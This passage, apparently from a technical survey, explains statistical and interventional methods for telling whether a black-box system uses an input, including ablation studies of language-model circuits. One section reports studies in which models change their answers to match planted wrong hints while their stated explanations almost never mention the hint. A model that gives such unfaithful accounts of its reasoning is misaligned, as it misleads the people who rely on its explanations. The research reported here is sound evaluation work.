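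Model-X knockoffs extend this idea to many inputs at once. Raskutti and colleagues place them among the methods that test whether an input adds information to all the others. The procedure is:

1. Generate an imitation of each input, called a knockoff, without using the output. Swapping any of the inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs and knockoffs unchanged.
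2. Fit a model to the inputs and knockoffs together. For each input, compute W, its importance in the model minus that of its knockoff.
3. Find the smallest positive threshold t at which (1 + the number of inputs with W ≤ −t) divided by the number with W ≥ t is at most q.
4. Report the inputs with W ≥ t.

An input that adds no information is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one. The number of large negative values is therefore a rough estimate of how many large positive values are false alarms. The expected share of false alarms among the reported inputs is at most q, however the output depends on the inputs. A poor model in step 2 makes the method miss inputs but doesn't raise this limit.

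The numerator in step 3 is at least 1, so with q = 10% the method reports either no inputs or at least ten, which makes it useless for a box with four inputs. It also relies on an accurate distribution for the inputs, but for a black box this is often easier to get than a description of the output. An observer who generated the inputs knows their distribution exactly, and others may be able to estimate it from a large set of inputs that the box has never processed.

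### The generalised covariance measure: predicting averages well

Shah and Peters also propose a test that needs less knowledge of the inputs, the generalised covariance measure. The observer predicts X from Z and, separately, Y from Z, using any regression method. For each record i, the observer multiplies the two prediction errors:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − predicted xᵢ)(yᵢ − predicted yᵢ)

The test statistic is

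T = √N × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If X and Y are independent given Z, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. This mainly requires the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/N. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than 1/√N, which many regression methods achieve for reasonably smooth relationships. The earlier impossibility result still applies, because no regression could predict X from a hidden digit that it can't recover.

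Testing the errors for every kind of dependence would be less reliable. Shah and Peters give an example in which X and Y are each Z multiplied by an independent random number. X and Y are independent given Z, but both tend to have large errors when Z is far from zero, so the error sizes are related. A general test would pick up this relation and wrongly report that X and Y are dependent given Z. The covariance measure avoids this because the products Rᵢ are still zero on average.

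But the test misses effects that cancel out. In the XOR example, Y rises with A when B is 0 and falls with A by the same amount when B is 1. The average product of the errors is zero, so the test finds no evidence that the box uses A, and likewise for B. An observer who suspected an interaction could test a transformed input, such as A flipped whenever B is 1. Shah and Peters allow many such transformations at once, but the observer must choose them without looking at the data.

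### How much information a sample can prove

The number of records limits how much information an observer can show that an input carries. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider methods whose lower bound on mutual information is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution. They prove that with N ≥ 50 records, such a bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96. For 10,000 records, the limit is 34 bits. Proving that two variables share 100 bits would take about 90 trillion records.

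The explanation is similar to the birthday problem. If a variable has far more than N² equally common values, N records will probably contain no repeats. The observer then can't tell whether the number of values is a modest multiple of N² or vastly larger. N² equally common values have an entropy of 2 ln N, so the data can't prove that the entropy is much higher than that. The same limit applies to mutual information, which is never greater than the entropy of either variable.

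This limit affects outputs such as images and long texts, but not a yes/no output, which can carry at most 1 bit. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that MINE, an early neural estimator, gives accurate results with a moderate number of records. They suggest estimating two entropies from the prediction losses of trained models and subtracting one from the other. This can give realistic values for large amounts of information, but the result isn't guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound.

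Stronger guarantees are possible if both variables have a known, finite number of values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula for how many records are enough in the worst case. For two yes/no variables, about 265,000 records are enough to be 95% confident that the estimated mutual information is within 0.1 bits of the true value. The paper also derives an improved interval from the observed frequencies.

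### How neural estimators perform

Many neural estimators, called variational estimators, train a network to distinguish real pairs of X and Y from shuffled pairs. Generative estimators instead learn how the data are distributed. To test an estimator, researchers need data whose mutual information they know. One way is to pair images that share only a class, such as two pictures of the same randomly chosen digit. Their mutual information is then the entropy of the digit, or 3.3 bits.

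Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared variational, generative and nearest-neighbour estimators and found that no type was best everywhere:

- Nearest-neighbour estimators were more accurate than variational ones for data with few dimensions, and needed less computing. They were too expensive to run on most of the image data.
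- Variational estimators worked with as few as 500 records when the information was low, but could not measure large amounts. With one-dimensional variables and true values between 0 and 10 nats, their average error was still above 1 nat with 10,000 records.
- Generative estimators coped best with large amounts of information and many dimensions. With few records they tended to overestimate, which could make an unused input look relevant.

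All of the estimators did worse when Foresti and colleagues distorted the data with a reversible transformation, even though the transformation didn't change the mutual information. An estimator that does well on normally distributed data may therefore do badly once the same data are transformed.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) reports that a new variational estimator, InfoNCE-anchor, came closest to the true values on Gaussian data, film reviews and images of digits. However, those values ranged from 2 to 10 bits, and testing whether a box uses an input requires accuracy near 0. The benchmark also covered ordinary rather than conditional mutual information. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) warns that variational estimators may systematically underestimate dependence if the model is poorly trained.

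### Finding a few relevant inputs among many

Even a noise-free box can be hard to analyse if it has many yes/no inputs. *Learning Juntas* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2003) studies boxes that use k of n inputs, where the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Trying every set of k inputs, as REVEAL eventually does, takes about nᵏ steps. The paper's method takes about n^(0.704k), and *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) puts the fastest known at about n^(0.6k). For 10 relevant inputs among 1,000, ignoring smaller factors, the three methods take about 10³⁰, 10²¹ and 10¹⁸ steps.

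Mossel and colleagues combine two searches. The first is for a small set of inputs whose XOR correlates with the output. If there is such a set, the box uses every input in it. The second is for a way to write the rule as an XOR of simple terms, each of which is 1 only when a few particular inputs are all 1. Each record then gives a linear equation, and the observer can solve the equations together. Mossel and colleagues prove that for every rule, at least one of the searches succeeds without trying all sets of k inputs.

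The hardest case is noisy parity, in which the output is the XOR of k inputs but is sometimes flipped at random. Any k − 1 of these inputs together give no information about the output, which defeats a greedy search. Without noise, each sample gives a linear equation, and solving the equations finds the inputs quickly. Noise makes some of the equations wrong, and combining them compounds the errors. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) explains that the general problem of finding k relevant inputs reduces to noisy parity, so a fast method for noisy parity would also solve the general problem. According to *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024), nobody knows whether a fast method exists when k grows with the total number of inputs. The paper also proves that a fast way to estimate even roughly how many inputs are relevant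 would lead to a fast way to find them.

The obstacle is computing time rather than data. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) gives an algorithm that finds noisy parities of k out of n inputs. For a fixed noise level, the number of records it needs grows in proportion to k log n.

Entropy tests based on counting face a further limit, even without noise. Mossel and colleagues cite a result about methods that use only averages over the records, each accurate to within some tolerance τ. If there are N possible sets of k inputs, such a method needs at least τ²N averages. The result applies to counting because each estimated probability is an average over the records. With a million records, τ is about 0.001, so finding 10 inputs among 1,000 could require more than 10¹⁷ averages.

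Many rules are much easier than parity. If each relevant input can push the output in only one direction, every one of them correlates with the output on its own. The same is true of nearly all randomly chosen rules when k is large. Mossel and colleagues also show that if the inputs are independent but not fair, then for almost every choice of probabilities each relevant input has some correlation with the output. But the correlation can be tiny. For the XOR of ten inputs that each equal 1 in 60% of records, it is about one two-millionth, and an observer would need trillions of records to detect it. An observer who can run the box on chosen inputs avoids this difficulty and can find the relevant ones quickly.

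### Signs of an unreliable result

Observers can check many of these problems with the records they already have:

| Sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A score falls as records are added | Upward bias from counting | Recompute it on random halves of the records. The bias roughly doubles, so the average rise is about equal to the bias in the full estimate. |
| A corrected score is well below 0 or above the output's entropy | Nearly empty groups | Count the records in each group, and condition on fewer inputs if most have only one or two. |
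| Every input scores about 0 given the others | Nearly empty groups, or inputs that are near-copies of one another | Keep the recorded inputs but compute an artificial output from a known rule. See whether the test finds the inputs in that rule. |
| Surprisingly many inputs pass | A threshold that is too low | Add a noisy copy of a recorded input, which the box can't have used, and test it given all the real inputs. Over many fresh copies, it should pass no more often than the chosen level. |
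| The covariance measure finds nothing, but conditional mutual information is clearly positive | Effects that cancel on average | Choose a transformed input on half of the records and test it on the other half. |
| A neural estimate changes with the random seed or network size | Poor training or too few records | Estimate the information in shuffled pairs, which should be about 0. Then add increasing noise to the input and check that the estimate falls. |

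## Changing inputs and comparing outputs

An observer who can run the box can create informative cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in the records. In the XOR example, where Y = A XOR B, C is a noisy copy of A, and D is noise, the observer can change A, leave C alone and see Y flip.

The procedure is:

1. Choose starting cases, usually real ones from the records. Include cases with each kind of output, because an input may matter only in some of them.
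2. Choose a new value for one input. A yes/no input has only one alternative, but a measurement needs several. A box that responds only to temperatures between 37 and 39 °C gives the same output at 36 as at 40.
3. Run the box on the original case and on the changed case, keeping every other input and the random seed the same. (The seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices.)
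4. Compare the outputs in as much detail as the box provides. If the probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85, the decision stays the same, but the output still depends on the input.
5. Repeat this for many starting cases.
6. Change groups of inputs together.

If the box is noise-free or the observer can fix the seed, one pair of runs that differ only in the input being tested and give different outputs proves that the box uses that input. Otherwise, the observer should first run the unchanged case several times to see how much the output varies when no input changes. Which new value the observer chooses can also affect the result, especially if it creates a combination of inputs that the box never normally receives.

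Step 6 is necessary because some inputs matter only in combination. Datta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that approves only people who are both old and on a high income. For a young person on a low income, changing either input alone makes no difference. They also found that, in a classifier trained on real personal data, replacing any single input had no chance of changing the outcome for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined.

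Changing several inputs at once can also hide a dependence. For example, flipping A and B together never changes Y. Giving both new random values avoids this problem, because Y then changes half the time.

### Paired toggles and average effects

A paired toggle compares two runs of the same case. An average effect compares many runs in which the observer sets the input to one value with many runs in which the observer sets it to another, while the other inputs vary as usual:

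average effect of A = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0))

In the XOR example, flipping A always flips Y, but the average effect is 0 because both probabilities are ½. Half of the flips change Y from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0, so they cancel out in the average. An observer who looked only at average effects would conclude that the box uses none of its four inputs.

Medical trials have to rely on averages because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. With a program, the observer can run the same case both ways, which saves many runs even when the effects don't cancel. Suppose a box outputs "yes" in about half of all cases, and switching on one input turns "no" into "yes" in 1% of them. If the observer toggles that input in 299 cases, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. With two separate groups of cases, the observer would need about 65,000 runs in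 each group for a 95% chance of a significant difference at the 5% level, because the other inputs cause so much variation.

A nonzero average effect proves that the system depends on the input, but an average effect of zero proves little. Sometimes the average is what the observer wants to know, for example when a regulator asks how the share of women hired would change.

### How many toggles are enough

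The influence of a yes/no input is the probability that flipping it changes the output in a randomly chosen case:

Infᵢ(f) = P[f(x) ≠ f(x with input i flipped)]

This is a standard definition in theoretical computer science, and *Gowers Uniformity, Influence of Variables, and PCPs* uses it for the case where every bit is fair. In the XOR example, A and B each have an influence of 1, and C and D each have an influence of 0.

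If an input has influence p, the chance that m random toggles all fail to reveal it is (1 − p)ᵐ. For a 95% chance of detection, an observer needs about 3/p toggles. So if 300 toggles produce no change, the influence is probably below 1%, but it may not be 0.

Inputs that the box certainly uses can have very little influence. Take a box that outputs the AND of ten fair bits, which is 1 only if all ten are 1. Flipping one bit changes the output only if the other nine are all 1, so each influence is (½)⁹ = 1/512. The number of toggles needed for a 95% chance of detecting one of these inputs is

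m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/512) ≈ 1,530

If the output is the XOR of ten bits, toggling a bit once is enough to show that the output depends on it, because every flip changes the output. This makes XOR the easiest kind of rule to detect by toggling, although it is the hardest to detect in records.

Influence also depends on how the observer draws the starting cases, so *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) defines it relative to a probability distribution. If each bit equals 1 in 90% of cases, the influence of each input to the AND rises to 0.9⁹ = 0.39, and seven toggles are enough. An observer who doesn't know which values the box responds to can vary the proportion of 1s. If the number of 1s among the other nine bits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, all nine are 1 a tenth of the time, and 29 toggles are enough. A single recorded case in which the AND is 1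 would be better still, because toggling each input once from that case reveals all ten.

### Finding an input by repeated halving

Toggling inputs one at a time is slow when there are many of them. If the observer already has two cases, x and y, with different outputs, a halving search quickly finds an input that the box uses:

1. List the inputs on which x and y differ.
2. Make a hybrid case by copying x but taking half of the listed inputs from y.
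3. Run the hybrid. Its output must differ from that of x or that of y. Keep the hybrid and the case whose output differs from it.
4. Repeat with these two cases until they differ in only one input.

The last two cases are a paired toggle, so they prove that the box uses the remaining input. Each run halves the number of candidates, so a search over 1,024 yes/no inputs takes at most ten runs. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018) gives the general figure as on the order of log n runs for n inputs.

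In the XOR example, suppose x has all four inputs at 0, so Y = 0, and y has A, C and D at 1 and B at 0, so Y = 1. The observer starts from x and changes A and C to their values in y. This gives Y = 1, so D is no longer a candidate. Changing only A also gives Y = 1, so after two runs the observer can attribute the difference to A rather than C.

To find further inputs, the observer gives the ones already found the same values in both cases and looks for another pair with different outputs. Suppose the output is the AND of ten of 1,024 fair bits. About 3,070 random runs give a 95% chance of finding a case in which the output is 1. (An observer who suspected an AND could set every input to 1 instead.) The observer then searches between this case and one in which every input is 0 to find a first relevant input, sets that input to 1 in the second case, and searches again. The ten searches take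 about 100 runs in total. Testing each of the 1,024 inputs with random toggles would take about 1.6 million pairs of runs.

Choosing the inputs also makes learning much easier than working from records. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys methods for both situations. With chosen inputs, learning a box that uses k of n inputs takes time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ. For 10 relevant inputs among 1,000, 2¹⁰ is only 1,024, while the fastest known method for learning from records needs roughly 10¹⁸ steps.

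The factor of 2ᵏ is unavoidable in the worst case. A box might output 1 for a single unknown combination of values for k inputs and 0 otherwise, and each run that gives 0 rules out only one combination. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (2017) shows that learning such a rule takes at least 2ᵏ runs.

Noise makes the halving search unreliable, because one wrong output can send it to the wrong half. Repeating each run and taking the majority output usually solves this. Repetition makes even noisy parity easy to test. If a box outputs the XOR of ten bits but gets it wrong 10% of the time, flipping an input changes the output in 82% of pairs of runs if the box uses that input, and in 18% if it doesn't. An observer who tests each input with 20 pairs, and calls it used if the outputs differ in at least half of them, will misclassify an unused input about once in a thousand tests.

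### Permutation importance

Many methods summarise the results of a large number of changes as one score per input. They average different things, so a score of zero means different things in different methods.

To compute permutation importance, the observer shuffles one input's values among the cases, runs the box on the altered cases and measures how much worse the outputs match some target:

permutation importance of Xⱼ = average error after shuffling Xⱼ − average error before

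This differs from the permutation test for recorded data, which shuffles the records without running the box again.

If the target is the box's own original output, the error before shuffling is 0, so the score is the share of cases in which shuffling changes the output. A and B each score ½, because half of the cases receive the same value as before, and C and D score 0. A true score of 0 then means that the output never changes when the observer replaces the input's value in any recorded case with any other recorded value and keeps the other inputs the same.

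Analysts of learned models usually compare the outputs with the correct answers instead. A score of 0 is then much weaker evidence, because the changes may correct as many errors as they cause. A model that does no better than chance can score 0 on every input, including those that determine its output.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output, which is its average squared distance from its mean. They assume that the inputs are independent, which an observer who sets the inputs can arrange by drawing each one separately. Every input has two indices:

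first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index: S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that an input explains on its own. The total index is the average share that remains when all the other inputs are fixed, so it also includes the input's joint effects with others. For A and B in the XOR example, the first-order index is 0 and the total index is 1. Each input to the AND of ten has a first-order index of about 0.001 and a total index of about 0.50. Total indices can add up to more than 1 because each joint effect counts in full toward the total index of every input involved.

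If the first-order index is 0, the average output is the same for every value of the input, but the box may still use the input. If the total index is 0, the output doesn't depend on the input at all, except for combinations of inputs with zero probability. The difference between the two indices is similar to the difference between the information an input carries alone and the information it adds to all the others.

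Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, used these indices to find which parts of an image affect a classifier. A simpler method covers one part at a time, but covering one eye or the mouth may hardly affect the recognition of a face, while covering both changes it considerably. Their method estimates the indices as follows:

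- Draw two tables, P and R, each with N random cases.
- For each input i, make a hybrid table by copying P but taking the column for input i from R.
- Run the box on every case in all the tables.
- Compare P with the hybrid, row by row. They differ only in input i, so half of the average squared difference between their outputs, divided by the variance, estimates the total index.
- Compare R with the hybrid. They share only input i, so 1 minus the same calculation estimates the first-order index.

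For d inputs, this takes N(d + 2) runs. An image divided into an 11 by 11 grid has 121 inputs, so with N = 32 the method needs 3,936 runs. For a yes/no output, the squared difference is 1 when the output changes and 0 when it doesn't. The total index is therefore the share of paired changes that alter the output, divided by twice the variance of the output.

### Quantitative Input Influence

Datta and colleagues' Quantitative Input Influence (QII) lets the observer choose which property of the output to study. If Q is that property, the influence of input i is

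ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

where X₋ᵢUᵢ is the original case with input i replaced by a value drawn independently from its usual distribution. Q could be the share of women hired, the difference in hiring rates between men and women, or the outcome for one person. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400.

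The meaning of a zero score depends on Q. If Q is the overall share of cases with Y = 1, A and B both score 0 in the XOR example. If the inputs are independent, every input of every box scores 0 for this Q, because the altered cases have the same distribution as the originals. Datta and colleagues also define a score for whether an input is pivotal, meaning that replacing it changes the person's outcome. Averaged over everyone, this score equals permutation importance measured against the box's own outputs, and a zero means the same thing for both.

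### Shapley values

QII also applies to groups of inputs. The observer replaces the whole group with values from another case, and the extra influence that an input adds to a group is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where v(S) is the influence of group S. This extra influence varies with the group, so Datta and colleagues average it using the Shapley value, which economists developed for sharing revenue among the members of a team:

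φᵢ = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / [n × (number of groups of size |S| among the other n − 1 inputs)], summing over all groups S that exclude i

Equivalently, the observer adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one contributes, and averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so the observer averages over a random sample of orders instead.

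The Shapley value is the only score with all of the following properties:

- The scores add up to the influence of all the inputs together.
- Two inputs that add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- An input's score can't fall if it adds at least as much to every group as before.

In the XOR example, let v(S) be the share of cases in which redrawing the group S changes Y. Redrawing A, B or both changes Y half the time. Whichever of the two comes first in the order therefore adds ½, and the other adds nothing, so A and B each score ¼. C and D score 0.

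An input that adds nothing to any group always scores 0, but a score of 0 doesn't always mean that the input adds nothing. With this choice of v and independent inputs, adding an input to the redrawn group never makes the output change less often on average, so no contribution is negative and a score of 0 means that the input is unused. With correlated inputs, positive and negative contributions can cancel. If B were an exact copy of A, redrawing either one alone would change Y half the time, but redrawing them together would never change it, and both would score 0. Versions of the Shapley value also differ in how they fill in the inputs outside the group, which matters when inputs are correlated.

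*Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* defines the Shapley value slightly differently, as an input's influence when every possible number of 1s among the other inputs is equally likely. This is the same scheme that reduced the AND of ten to 29 toggles, and each of those ten inputs scores 1/10. Influence ignores the direction of a change, so contributions could not cancel under this definition, and A and B would each score 1.

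The scores compare as follows. The Sobol indices are for inputs drawn independently.

| Score | A or B in the XOR example | Each input to an AND of ten fair bits | Does a true zero mean that the input is unused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0 | 0.002 | No |
| Influence | 1 | 0.002 | Yes, if every combination can occur |
| Permutation importance, against the box's own outputs | 0.5 | 0.001 | Yes, for the recorded values |
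| First-order Sobol index | 0 | 0.001 | No |
| Total Sobol index | 1 | 0.50 | Yes, if every combination can occur |
| QII for the overall share of 1s | 0 | 0 | No |
| Shapley value of the share of changed outputs | 0.25 | 0.0002 | Yes, if the inputs are independent and every combination can occur |

### Editing the prompt of a language model

A prompt doesn't come with a list of inputs, so the observer has to decide what counts as one, such as a hint, a patient's gender or the name of a variable in a piece of code. The model's answers vary from run to run, so researchers often compare many answers to each version of the prompt.

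In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an automated investigator that tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt for each unexpected behaviour and collects 30 responses to each version. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but "max" was not the largest value the function could return. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

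Other researchers add a hint and see whether the answer changes to match it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, took 2,116 multiple-choice questions and added a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. Three small models answered every question with and without this sentence. They chose the named option 63.8 to 68.3 percentage points more often with it. They chose that option about 22% of the time without the hint, so counting every answer that matched the hint would have exaggerated its effect. The models' explanations could not replace the experiment, because in three of the four models whose explanations Eftekharizadeh examined, they attributed the answer to the hint in at most 1.8% of cases.

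Larger models also follow hints. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), wrong hints in medical questions moved 72% to 82% of answers to the hinted option in versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Answers moved to the hinted wrong option at average rates of 20.2% to 44.6%, depending on the model.

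Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of these changes could be random. One of the six hints gives a rough idea of how many. It only reordered the options to put the wrong answer first, and the answer changed to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. Random variation therefore probably explains little of the overall effect.

Small effects are harder to interpret, because an edit changes the wording as well as the fact being tested. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions for which gender should not matter. An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. They also reworded one sentence in each question without changing its meaning, altering about as much text as the gender swap had. The model changed its answer in 14.1% of these, which was not significantly different. A 70-billion-parameter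 model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a small but significant difference (p = 0.038).

Yang and colleagues also repeated an earlier study that changed the patient's gender or the writing style in 100 patient descriptions. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a significantly larger effect than rewording, and none of the five involved gender. Comparing the edits only with repeated runs of the same prompt would not have been enough, because 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than the random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than that of rewording. Comparing with rewording could still detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's.

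These results don't show that the models ignore gender. If changing only the gendered words changes the answers by more than random variation, the output depends on those words. The rewording test checks whether they matter more than other wording. It may be too strict, because some rewordings may have changed the meaning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and 100 descriptions are too few to detect small effects.

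Comparing only how often answers change can also miss a consistent bias. A gender swap might always push answers in the same direction, while rewording pushes them both ways equally often. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured direction when they had a model classify 4,472 short biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the decision only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, but changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by nearly 40%. The model was usually so confident that this shift rarely changed its decision. Detecting the bias required the model's probabilities, which some providers don't release.

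## When an ablation gives the wrong answer

An ablation is an intervention meant to remove an input's information. The observer replaces the input's value with zero, its average or its value in another case, and checks whether the output changes. Researchers use ablations mainly on the internal components of neural networks. Ablating a component that matters can have no effect because another component does the same job. An ablation can also have a large effect when the component carries no information, because the replacement value disrupts the rest of the system.

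### Redundant inputs

Suppose Y = A OR B, and both inputs start at 1. Setting either input to 0 by itself leaves Y at 1, because the other is still 1, but setting both to 0 changes Y to 0. An observer who removed one input at a time would conclude that the system uses neither. The usual sign of redundancy is that removing any one input has little effect, but removing a large group breaks the system.

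Adding inputs to an empty case reveals what removing them from a full case misses, and the reverse is true for AND:

| Test | Y = A OR B | Y = A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Start with both at 1 and set one to 0 | Y stays the same | Y changes |
| Start with both at 0 and set one to 1 | Y changes | Y stays the same |

Testing the removal of each input from the full case and the addition of each input to the empty case takes about 2n runs for n inputs. For some rules, neither test finds a relevant input. For example, if a box outputs 1 when at least two of its four inputs are 1, the output stays at 1 when one input is removed from the full case and at 0 when one is added to the empty case. A halving search between the full and empty cases still finds a relevant input in two more runs, because it always ends with two cases that differ in only one input and give different outputs.

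### Self-repair in language models

A language model scores each possible next word using the sum of its layers' outputs. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the predicted word. Its ablation effect is how much that score drops when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers that use it.

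In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, removing one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) made a later attention layer contribute more. Some later layers that had been lowering the score also lowered it less. The developers had not used dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, so the model had not learned to compensate from dropout.

Later research found several mechanisms behind this. One is normalisation, which rescales the total to a standard size. If removing a component makes the total smaller, rescaling enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect by removing a head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) from the last attention layer of the small model Pythia-160M, where only normalisation could make up for the loss.

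An ablation can also give the wrong answer because components that normally oppose the removed one weaken once it is gone. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving attention heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. Backup heads contributed more as the removals went on, and by the tenth removal the heads that suppress copying had almost stopped suppressing it.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is already present in the intact model and is not a reaction to damage. Suppose one component adds 10 to a score and a later one always subtracts 40% of that. The first component's direct effect is 10, but removing it also removes the 4 that the later component subtracted, so the score falls by only 6. The ablation effect is smaller than the direct effect even without any repair.

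Ranking components by the effect of ablating each one alone can miss the backups. GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, can complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. Earlier work on this task, called indirect object identification, had identified three main heads and eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one alone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head with a probability of 0.60, compared with 0.50 by chance. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the three main heads were removed raised this probability to 0.94.

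That method needs a set of main components to remove first. Without one, an observer might have to test all 10,296 pairs of heads, or all 487,344 sets of three. Removing several components may also have a large effect only because it disturbs the system more. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) therefore compared ablations in an image model with random changes of the same size in the same place. The compensation depended on what the removed blocks had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

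Removing components together can also hide a dependence if their effects cancel. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore treats a set of components as unimportant only if the output stays the same when any combination of them is removed, wholly or partly. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method tests random ones and also searches for the most damaging.

### Choosing the replacement value

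*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares several ways to ablate a component. Let c(x) be the component's value when the network processes x, X′ another input drawn at random, and E an average over inputs. For an example, take a box with two inputs, a fair bit A and a K that always equals 5. Its output Y is 1 if A × K is at least 5 and 0 otherwise, so normally Y = A. The last column of the table shows what each ablation does to K.

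| Ablation | Replacement for c(x) | Effect of ablating K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Y is always 0, so half the outputs change |
| Mean | E[c(X′)] | None |
| Resample | c(X′) | None |
| Counterfactual | c(π(x)), where π(x) is x with the information relevant to the task altered | None |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the outputs closest to the originals on average | None |

These results are consistent. Zero ablation proves functional dependence, because changing K while holding A fixed changes the output. Mean ablation shows that K explains none of the variation in the output, which is true of any constant, because a constant has zero entropy and therefore no mutual information with anything. If K were the pass mark of an exam, an auditor might want to know what would happen if it were 4 or 6. Neither ablation tests those values, so the auditor would have to try them.

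For inputs that do vary, an ablation with no effect can be good evidence that the box does not use the input. Suppose the box is noise-free and replacing an input with some constant never changes the output in any case that can occur. Then the input's conditional mutual information with the output, given the other inputs, is 0. If the inputs also have full support, meaning every combination of their values can occur, the box does not use that input. Any constant works, as long as the observer compares outputs case by case and not just average accuracy. But components inside a network rarely have full support because, as Li and Janson note, their values often determine one another.

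If an ablation does change the output, the size of the change is hard to interpret because it can have two causes, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or process a combination of values it has not received before. Setting K to 0 is pure spoofing, because K carried no information to delete.

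Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by fixing the component at the constant that does the least damage. Let g(a) be the damage from fixing the component at a, measured as the average difference between the original and ablated outputs. If the replacement is random and independent of the input, the expected damage is an average of g(a) over the possible replacements. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so no such replacement does less damage than the best constant. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation is therefore spoofing.

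When Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on the name task, most of the damage was of this kind. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. They also compared the component rankings with those from counterfactual ablation, which replaced only the names in the sentence. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

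No formula gives the best constant. Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent, which may not reach the minimum. Optimal ablation doesn't solve redundancy either. If Y = A OR B and B is 1 in every case, no replacement for A changes Y.

An ablation with a larger effect is sometimes more useful. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tested heads in reasoning models with zero ablation, partly because practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Zero ablation removes a head's average output as well as its variation, so the paper treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on the head's complete output.

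### How the choice of ablation changes reported importance

A circuit is a part of a network that is thought to carry out a particular task. To test one, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the network's performance remains. For the name task, they subtract the wrong name's score from the right name's and express the result as a percentage of the same difference in the full model. The paper that identified the circuit in GPT-2 small reported 87%.

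Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways:

- Ablating connections instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating at every word position, not just the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Seven earlier studies of circuits and related components had each used a different procedure.

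Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that both predicts that a name comes next and selects the right one, while mean ablation tests for a circuit that selects the right name given that a name comes next. They show the same effect in a small network compiled from a known program. One of its connections matters only because it carries each word's position, which is the same for every input. Like K, this connection seems essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under resampling.

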